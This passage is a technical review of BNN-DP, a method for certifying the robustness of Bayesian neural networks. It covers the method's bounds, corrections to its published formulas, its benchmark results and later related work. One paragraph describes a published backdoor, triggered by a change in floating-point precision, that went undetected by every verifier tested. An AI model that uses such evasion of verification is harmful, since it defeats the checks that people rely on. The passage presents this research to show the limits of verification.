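In the example above, the means run from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations from 0.45 to 0.55. At the corners of this rectangle, $g$ is 0.904, 0.912, 1.101 and 1.105. The plane through the three highest points equals 0.908 at the remaining corner, so it is at or above $g$ at all four corners. Doubling it gives an upper bound on the mean output that rises from 1.816 at $x = 0.9$ to 2.209 at $x = 1.1$. The lower bound is exact because the mean output is linear in $x$. BNN-DP therefore recovers the exact range in this case.

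Any regression network with one hidden layer needs only this step, because $V_K$ is exactly affine when $h$ is the identity. For other continuous activations, two piecewise affine functions can bound the activation from above and below before the averaging starts.

### A main box and everything outside it

With two or more hidden layers, BNN-DP has to bound a curved value function over all the activations that might occur. Gaussian weights have no largest value, so neither do the activations, and one affine function that is valid for all of them is usually very loose. BNN-DP instead divides the possible pre-activations into a main box, which holds nearly all the probability, and the region outside it. Each region gets its own affine bounds. If $V_k(z) \le a_j \cdot z + b_j$ for activations from region $Z_j$, then

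$$V_{k-1}(z) \le \sum_j \Big( b_j\, \mathrm{Prob}(\zeta \in Z_j) + \sum_i a_{j,i}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\zeta_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{\zeta \in Z_j\}\big] \Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

To place the main box, BNN-DP chooses a small probability $\epsilon$ that may fall outside it. For a layer of $n$ neurons and a set $Z$ of activations from the previous layer, the edges are

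$$l_i = \min_{z\in Z}\left[m_i(z) - c\sqrt{s_i(z)}\right], \qquad u_i = \max_{z\in Z}\left[m_i(z) + c\sqrt{s_i(z)}\right]$$

with $c$ set so that a Gaussian falls within $c$ standard deviations of its mean with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{1/n}$. For 64 neurons and $\epsilon = 0.001$, $c$ is about 4.3. These are standard deviations of the weighted sum, not of single weights. The neuron with 100 inputs from the previous section would therefore need a range of about $43\sigma$ either side of its mean, where the weight box needed $300\sigma$.

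The pre-activations of different neurons are independent for fixed $z$, because their weights are. The probability of the box is therefore the product of the probabilities $p_i$ that each $\zeta_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. With $l_i^+ = \max(l_i, 0)$ and $u_i^+ = \max(u_i, 0)$, the part of neuron $i$'s mean activation that comes from inside the box is

$$\Big(\prod_{j\neq i} p_j\Big)\Big[ g(m_i - l_i^+, \sqrt{s_i}) - g(m_i - u_i^+, \sqrt{s_i}) + l_i^+\,\mathrm{Prob}(\zeta_i \ge l_i^+) - u_i^+\,\mathrm{Prob}(\zeta_i \ge u_i^+) \Big]$$

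The bracket is the integral from $l_i^+$ to $u_i^+$ of $\zeta_i$ times its density, and the product is the probability that all the other neurons are also inside their ranges. Every term depends on $z$, so BNN-DP bounds the probabilities by constants and the functions $g$ by affine functions, as before.

Subtracting this part from the full mean $g(m_i, \sqrt{s_i})$ gives the part from outside the box. In the two-weight network at $x = 1$, a box from −0.5 to 2.5 accounts for 1.0007 of the mean activation of 1.0042, and the outside contributes about 0.0036. Adams and colleagues use a simpler bound for unbounded regions. One form that is always valid is $\max(m_i, 0) + \sqrt{s_i/2\pi}$. Here it gives about 1.2, which is far too high because the formula ignores how little probability lies outside the box.

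BNN-DP also needs bounds on the value function outside the box. In classification, 0 and 1 always work, because $V_k$ is an average of softmax scores. In regression, the output is unbounded, but a ReLU network's output grows at most linearly with its activations, so affine bounds exist. These bounds may be loose, but they affect only the small part of the average that comes from outside the box.

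### Bounding the softmax

For classification, BNN-DP treats the softmax as one more step at the end and places a main box around the logits. Within the box, the score of class $i$ is lowest when its own logit is at its lowest and all the others are at their highest:

$$\beta_i^{\min} = \frac{e^{l_i}}{e^{l_i} + \sum_{j\ne i} e^{u_j}}$$

Swapping $l$ and $u$ gives the highest score. If the box has probability at least $P$, the mean score is at least $P\beta_i^{\min}$ and at most $P\beta_i^{\max} + (1-P)$.

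Suppose class A has a logit between 2 and 3, two other classes have logits between −1 and 0, and the box holds 99% of the probability. The score of A inside the box is at least $e^2/(e^2 + 2)$, or 0.787, so its mean score is at least 0.779 and the decision is safe. When no class is certain to exceed one half, a direct comparison may still succeed. Adams and colleagues prove that class $j$ cannot have a higher mean score than class $i$ if

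$$e^{u_j} - e^{l_i} + \left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)\sum_r e^{u_r} \le 0$$

This takes much less computation than FL's search over the softmax, but it loses some of the benefit of averaging. The bounds on the softmax are constants, so in the published algorithm the bounds on every earlier value function are constants too, and $g$ drops out. With one main box per layer, the lower bound on a class's mean score is $\beta_i^{\min}$ times the guaranteed probabilities of the boxes. The algorithm still uses the distribution of the weights to set each box's width, but within a box it assumes the worst combination of activations, whereas the regression version keeps the slopes and averages over the activations.

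### Two passes and their cost

The full algorithm makes a forward pass and then a backward pass. The forward pass starts from $T$, finds a main box for the first layer's pre-activations, applies the ReLU to it, and uses the result to find the next box. In regression, it can stop before the last hidden layer, where $V_K$ is already affine. The backward pass starts with $V_K$ or the softmax bounds. At each layer, it computes new bounds for every region of the layer before, until it reaches the input, where $T$ is the only region. If $T$ is a box, the algorithm can minimize an affine function over it by setting each input to its low or high end according to the sign of its slope.

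Without further splitting, the amount of computation is polynomial in the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. Splitting the main boxes gives tighter bounds, but the computation can then grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Halving the ranges of 20 neurons, for example, produces more than a million boxes. Adams and colleagues argue that only a few neurons are usually active and that splitting can focus on those. They cite research showing that small parts of a network can often be trained to match the whole, which supports the point only indirectly. Their own experiments are better evidence, because two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all of them.

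### Corrections to the printed formulas

Several formulas in the published paper contain errors, so the versions given here differ. In Proposition 4, which covers the mean inside a box, both shifted terms use the lower edge with a plus sign, so they cancel. They should subtract the lower and upper edges respectively, and the result needs the factor for the other neurons. Proposition 5, the bound for unbounded regions, halves the mean. For a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 1 and a region starting at 0, it gives an upper bound of 5.4, but the true value is about 10. Proposition 7, which places the main box, swaps the minimum and maximum. This can make the box hold less probability than stated, but the bounds stay sound because the outside region covers the rest. A plane through the three highest points is also not always above $g$. For means from −2 to −1 and standard deviations from 0.5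 to 1, the plane drops to −0.07 at the fourth corner, where $g$ is about 0. The accompanying code may not share these errors.

### Dropout and sampled posteriors

Adams and colleagues say that the method also extends to posteriors made up of finitely many networks, such as those from dropout or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For these, BNN-DP would replace the Gaussian formulas with a weighted average of fixed networks, which it would relax layer by layer.

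Theorem 1 applies to dropout if each layer switches its neurons off independently of the other layers. It must be changed for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, because each sample is a complete network and the weights in different layers are not independent. Suppose the hidden and output weights are both 1 in one sampled network and both 3 in another. At $x = 1$ their outputs are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. Averaging each layer separately gives $2 \times 2 = 4$, because it also pairs the hidden layer of one network with the output layer of the other. A sound version has to carry bounds back through each sampled network and average the resulting affine functions at the input before taking the minimum over $T$.

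Gaussian posteriors with correlated layers raise the same difficulty. Adams and colleagues propose dividing the correlated weights into regions and averaging over the regions, but this would bring back some of the computation needed to search the space of weights.

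## What the benchmarks show and how far the guarantees reach

Adams and colleagues tested BNN-DP on two regression datasets and three image classification datasets. The regression datasets are a noisy sine function of two inputs and Kin8nm, a set of readings from a robot arm with eight links. The image datasets are MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. All experiments ran on an 8-core CPU, and each result is an average over 100 test points. The only baseline is FL, with the weights truncated at 3 or 5 standard deviations, because Adams and colleagues knew of no other method that certified BNNs in a similar setting.

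In a preliminary test on a sine function of one input, BNN-DP's bounds followed the mean output closely for both networks, while FL's were much looser. For a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons, FL at 3 standard deviations bounded the mean between −7.07 and 9.31, although a sine runs from −1 to 1. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, whose posterior had less variance, the FL range was −0.65 to 1.54.

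### Regression widths

In regression, the measure of success is the output width $\gamma$, the gap between the certified upper and lower bounds on the mean output. The table gives the widths for Kin8nm. The last column divides BNN-DP's width by the side length of the input box, which is twice the radius $\varepsilon$.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Radius $\varepsilon$ | BNN-DP | FL (5 std) | FL (3 std) | BNN-DP width ÷ box side |
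|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 45.4 | 24.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 512 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 12.6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.070 | 31.3 | 10.8 | 35 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.001 | 0.240 | 1,460 | 421 | 120 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 9,421 | 2,716 | 484 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.0005 | 0.348 | 12,639 | 59,305 | 348 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.0005 | 0.964 | 433,149 | 232,812 | 964 |
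| 3 | 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 3,441,471 | 21,877,545 | 69,488 |

BNN-DP's bounds are tighter in every row, and for one hidden layer their width hardly depends on the number of neurons. The pattern was the same on the sine task, with widths of about 0.04 for one hidden layer and up to 14.2 for three.

The last column shows how quickly the bounds loosen with depth. The raw widths partly hide this because Adams and colleagues used smaller boxes for deeper networks. A one-layer network's certified width is about twice the side of the input box. The ratio is 35 for two layers of 64 neurons and nearly 70,000 for three layers of 256. All nine networks learned the same task, so if they fit it about equally well, their mean outputs should be about equally steep, and most of the growth in the ratio must be looseness in the bounds. The three-layer network's width of 69.5 for an input box only 0.001 across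 is of no practical use, even though FL's is far worse.

Some of FL's bounds are also probably loose because its gradient descent stopped at poor multipliers, rather than because of limits in the method. A cut-off at 3 standard deviations allows a smaller range of weights than one at 5, so it should give tighter bounds. But the bounds at 3 standard deviations are about five times looser for three layers of 64 neurons, and about six times looser for three layers of 256. The largest ratios between the two methods may therefore overstate BNN-DP's advantage over a well-tuned FL.

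### Certified radii for images

In classification, the comparison is between certified radii, where larger is better. The table shows a selection.

| Network | BNN-DP | FL (5 std) | FL (3 std) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0102 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 256 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
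| Fashion MNIST, 1 layer of 64 | 0.0128 | 0.0077 | 0.0080 |
| Fashion MNIST, 3 layers of 256 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Fashion MNIST, 1 convolutional layer + 1 layer of 64 | 0.00065 | 0.00112 | 0.00122 |
| Fashion MNIST, 2 convolutional layers + 1 layer of 64 | 0.00061 | 0.00109 | 0.00117 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers | 0.00007 | 0.00009 | 0.00010 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00019 | 0.00021 |

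On fully connected networks, BNN-DP's radius is usually 1.5 to 2 times as large as FL's. This advantage is much smaller than in regression, probably because BNN-DP uses constant bounds for classification.

The radii are small. Adams and colleagues do not state how they scaled the pixels, but pixel values commonly run from 0 to 1. On that scale, one step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The average radius would then be three to four steps for one-layer MNIST networks, less than one step for the three-layer and convolutional networks, and as little as a fiftieth of a step for CIFAR-10. When the radius is less than one step, the box around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, so the certificate would not rule out any attack on the stored file.

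FL certifies a larger radius than BNN-DP on all four convolutional networks, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. Adams and colleagues call the difference slight and attribute it to FL's truncation of the posterior, which leaves out more as networks grow, whereas BNN-DP always covers the whole posterior. This explanation does not fit the results well. Roughly 80,000 of the weights in the Fashion MNIST network with one convolutional layer are Gaussian, so a cut-off at 5 standard deviations discards less than 5% of the posterior. The same cut-off discards about 21% for the MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, yet BNN-DP certifies nearly twice FL's radius on that network.

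Another possible explanation is the training method, though the experiments do not establish the cause. Adams and colleagues trained the convolutional layers with dropout and the remaining layers with Bayes by Backprop, a form of Gaussian variational inference. If the posteriors had little variance, averaging gave BNN-DP little benefit, while its constant bounds still reduced its precision.

It is also unclear whether the convolutional certificates are sound. BNN-DP rewrites a convolution as an equivalent fully connected layer, but the neurons of that layer share random weights, so they are not independent. The formula for the probability of a main box requires independence, and Adams and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this.

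### Four orders of magnitude

Adams and colleagues summarize their results as an improvement of up to four orders of magnitude in both tightness and computational efficiency. In regression, the gain in tightness can be even larger. On Kin8nm with three layers of 128 neurons, FL's width at 5 standard deviations is about 450,000 times BNN-DP's. In classification, the radius improves by at most a factor of 2.5.

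The reported times do not support the claim about speed. They are averages over all architectures for a given dataset:

| Task | BNN-DP (seconds) | FL, 5 std | FL, 3 std | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, two inputs | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.7 | none |
| Kin8nm | 13.2 | 7.5 | 7.6 | none (about 1.7 times slower) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 15.2 | 859.2 | 805.3 | 53–57 times |
| Fashion MNIST, fully connected | 22.1 | 767.6 | 760.2 | 34–35 times |
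| Fashion MNIST, convolutional | 3.7 | 545.5 | 319.3 | 86–147 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.8 | 250.7 | 201.2 | 112–139 times |

The speed-up, about two orders of magnitude at best, appears only in classification, where FL has to search over the softmax and BNN-DP does not. Adams and colleagues report a 93% larger certified radius on average and a speed-up of around three orders of magnitude on Fashion MNIST, but their table gives an average improvement of about 78% over FL at 5 standard deviations and a speed-up of about 35 times. Individual networks may have exceeded these averages.

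### A rerun by another group

In *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran BNN-DP as a baseline for their own method, RAC-BNN. BNN-DP produced widths of 0.065 on the one-input sine, 0.137 on Kin8nm and 1.572 on MNIST, in 6 to 25 seconds. RAC-BNN achieved a width of 0.1 on all three tasks in 2 to 4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues present the MNIST result as a 94% improvement in tightness.

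But the two widths measure different things. RAC-BNN samples both inputs and weights at random and estimates the average output over both. Its width is the margin of error of that estimate, which the user can make as small as desired by drawing more samples. BNN-DP's width covers the mean output at every input in $T$, including the worst one. If a network returned its input unchanged and $T$ ran from 0 to 1, any correct bounds covering every input would be at least 1 wide, whereas RAC-BNN could estimate the average of 0.5 to any desired precision. A rare adversarial input would barely affect that average. RAC-BNN's bounds also hold only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

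The MNIST result is still informative about BNN-DP. It bounds the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This difference lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the BNN is right. Any range wider than 1 has to include 0, so a width of 1.572 certifies nothing. Zhang and colleagues set the perturbation limit for MNIST at 0.1, nearly seven times the largest average radius in the original experiments. If the pixel scales match, it is unsurprising that BNN-DP fails at that distance.

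### No direct comparison with weight sets

Adams and colleagues did not run BNN-DP against the weight-set method, whose 2020 version did not certify decisions. The only assessment of the two is a remark by Wicker and colleagues that BNN-DP is more precise. Patanè and Laurenti co-wrote both papers, so the assessment is not independent, but Wicker and colleagues conceded the point despite having a stake in the weight-set method.

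The theory mostly supports this claim, because BNN-DP averages over the weights before taking the worst case over inputs, while weight-set methods take the worst case first. This difference in order also means that BNN-DP isn't a special case of the weight-set framework, even though both use bound propagation.

In classification, whether BNN-DP or weight sets do better could still depend on the posterior. When the weights barely vary, one box can hold nearly all the probability, and weight sets with linear bounds keep the slopes that BNN-DP's constant bounds discard. Weight sets might well do better on the MNIST networks from the 2020 paper, whose posteriors are very narrow. Batten and colleagues also tested two networks with broader posteriors. A fair comparison would need networks of both kinds.

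### From the theorem to the running system

A BNN-DP certificate is a statement about the exact mean under $q$. A deployed BNN normally estimates this mean by sampling a finite number of networks and averaging their outputs, and the estimate can fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose BNN-DP proves that the correct class has a mean score of at least 0.55 throughout $T$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average score of $n$ sampled networks at a given input drops to 0.5 or below with a probability of at most

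$$e^{-2n(0.05)^2}$$

This bound is about 0.7% for 1,000 networks but 61% for 100, which is too high to guarantee much. The inequality also assumes that the input was chosen without knowledge of the sampled networks. If a system samples its networks once and reuses them, an attacker may be able to find inputs on which that sample fails.

The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this difference to trigger a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. The network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other, and every verifier they tested missed the backdoor. They did not test BNN-DP, but its proofs do not account for rounding either. The danger is greatest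 when an attacker has built the network; in an honestly trained one, rounding would matter mainly where a certificate holds by a very small margin.

### From the mean to the whole output distribution

An example from Fashion MNIST, given by Zhang and colleagues, shows how much a safe average can hide. Under random pixel noise of up to 0.1, the difference between the best wrong score and the correct score averaged −0.191, so the BNN was right on average. Over the worst half of the outcomes the average was 0.443, and over the worst quarter it was 0.885, which means that these outcomes were confidently wrong. (Each figure has a margin of error of 0.1.)

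In *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, Adams and colleagues approximate the entire distribution of outputs instead of only its mean. At a given input, the first layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian. The activation function would turn this Gaussian into a distribution with no convenient formula, so the method first replaces the Gaussian with a finite set of points, each with the probability of the region closest to it. Passing points through an activation function is easy, and combining each one with the next layer's Gaussian weights gives a Gaussian, so the result is a mixture with one Gaussian per point. To limit the number of components, the method merges similar ones before it repeats the process at the next layer.

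Both the replacement and the merging introduce errors, which the method bounds in the 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If $\hat W_k$ bounds the error on reaching layer $k$, then

$$\hat W_{k+1} = L_k\left(\hat W_k + \text{merging error} + \text{discretization error}\right)$$

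where $L_k$ limits how much the activation function and the next layer's random weights can stretch distances. Using more points and merging less makes the bound as small as desired, although in the worst case the number of points grows exponentially with the width of the layer. In practice most of the variance tends to sit in a few neurons, so the other directions need only one point each.

The approximations are very good, but the proved error bounds are much looser than the estimated errors. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, ten points per component gave an estimated error of about 0.1% of the typical size of the output. The proved bound was 45%, around 350 times larger. With one hidden layer, the proved bound was 5%. As in BNN-DP, the guarantee weakens with depth, here because the factors $L_k$ assume worst-case stretching and are multiplied together.

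The newer method complements BNN-DP but does not replace it. A bound on the Wasserstein distance also limits the error in the mean, so the method can check the quantity that BNN-DP certifies, but only at a finite list of inputs. It runs forwards from those inputs, whereas BNN-DP runs backwards from the output and covers every point in $T$. Adams and colleagues say that adversarial robustness would require approximations that hold over a continuous set of inputs, which they leave to future work.

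*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) applies the same technique in control theory, where the idea of treating layers as time steps came from. It covers systems that follow a fixed non-linear rule and receive random noise at each step. The distributions of the starting state and the noise can be unknown, as long as each lies within a known Wasserstein distance of a given Gaussian mixture. At every step, the method computes a new mixture and a radius around it within which the true distribution is guaranteed to lie. If the rule pulls nearby states closer together, the radius settles at a finite value, so the guarantee can hold for an unlimited number of steps.
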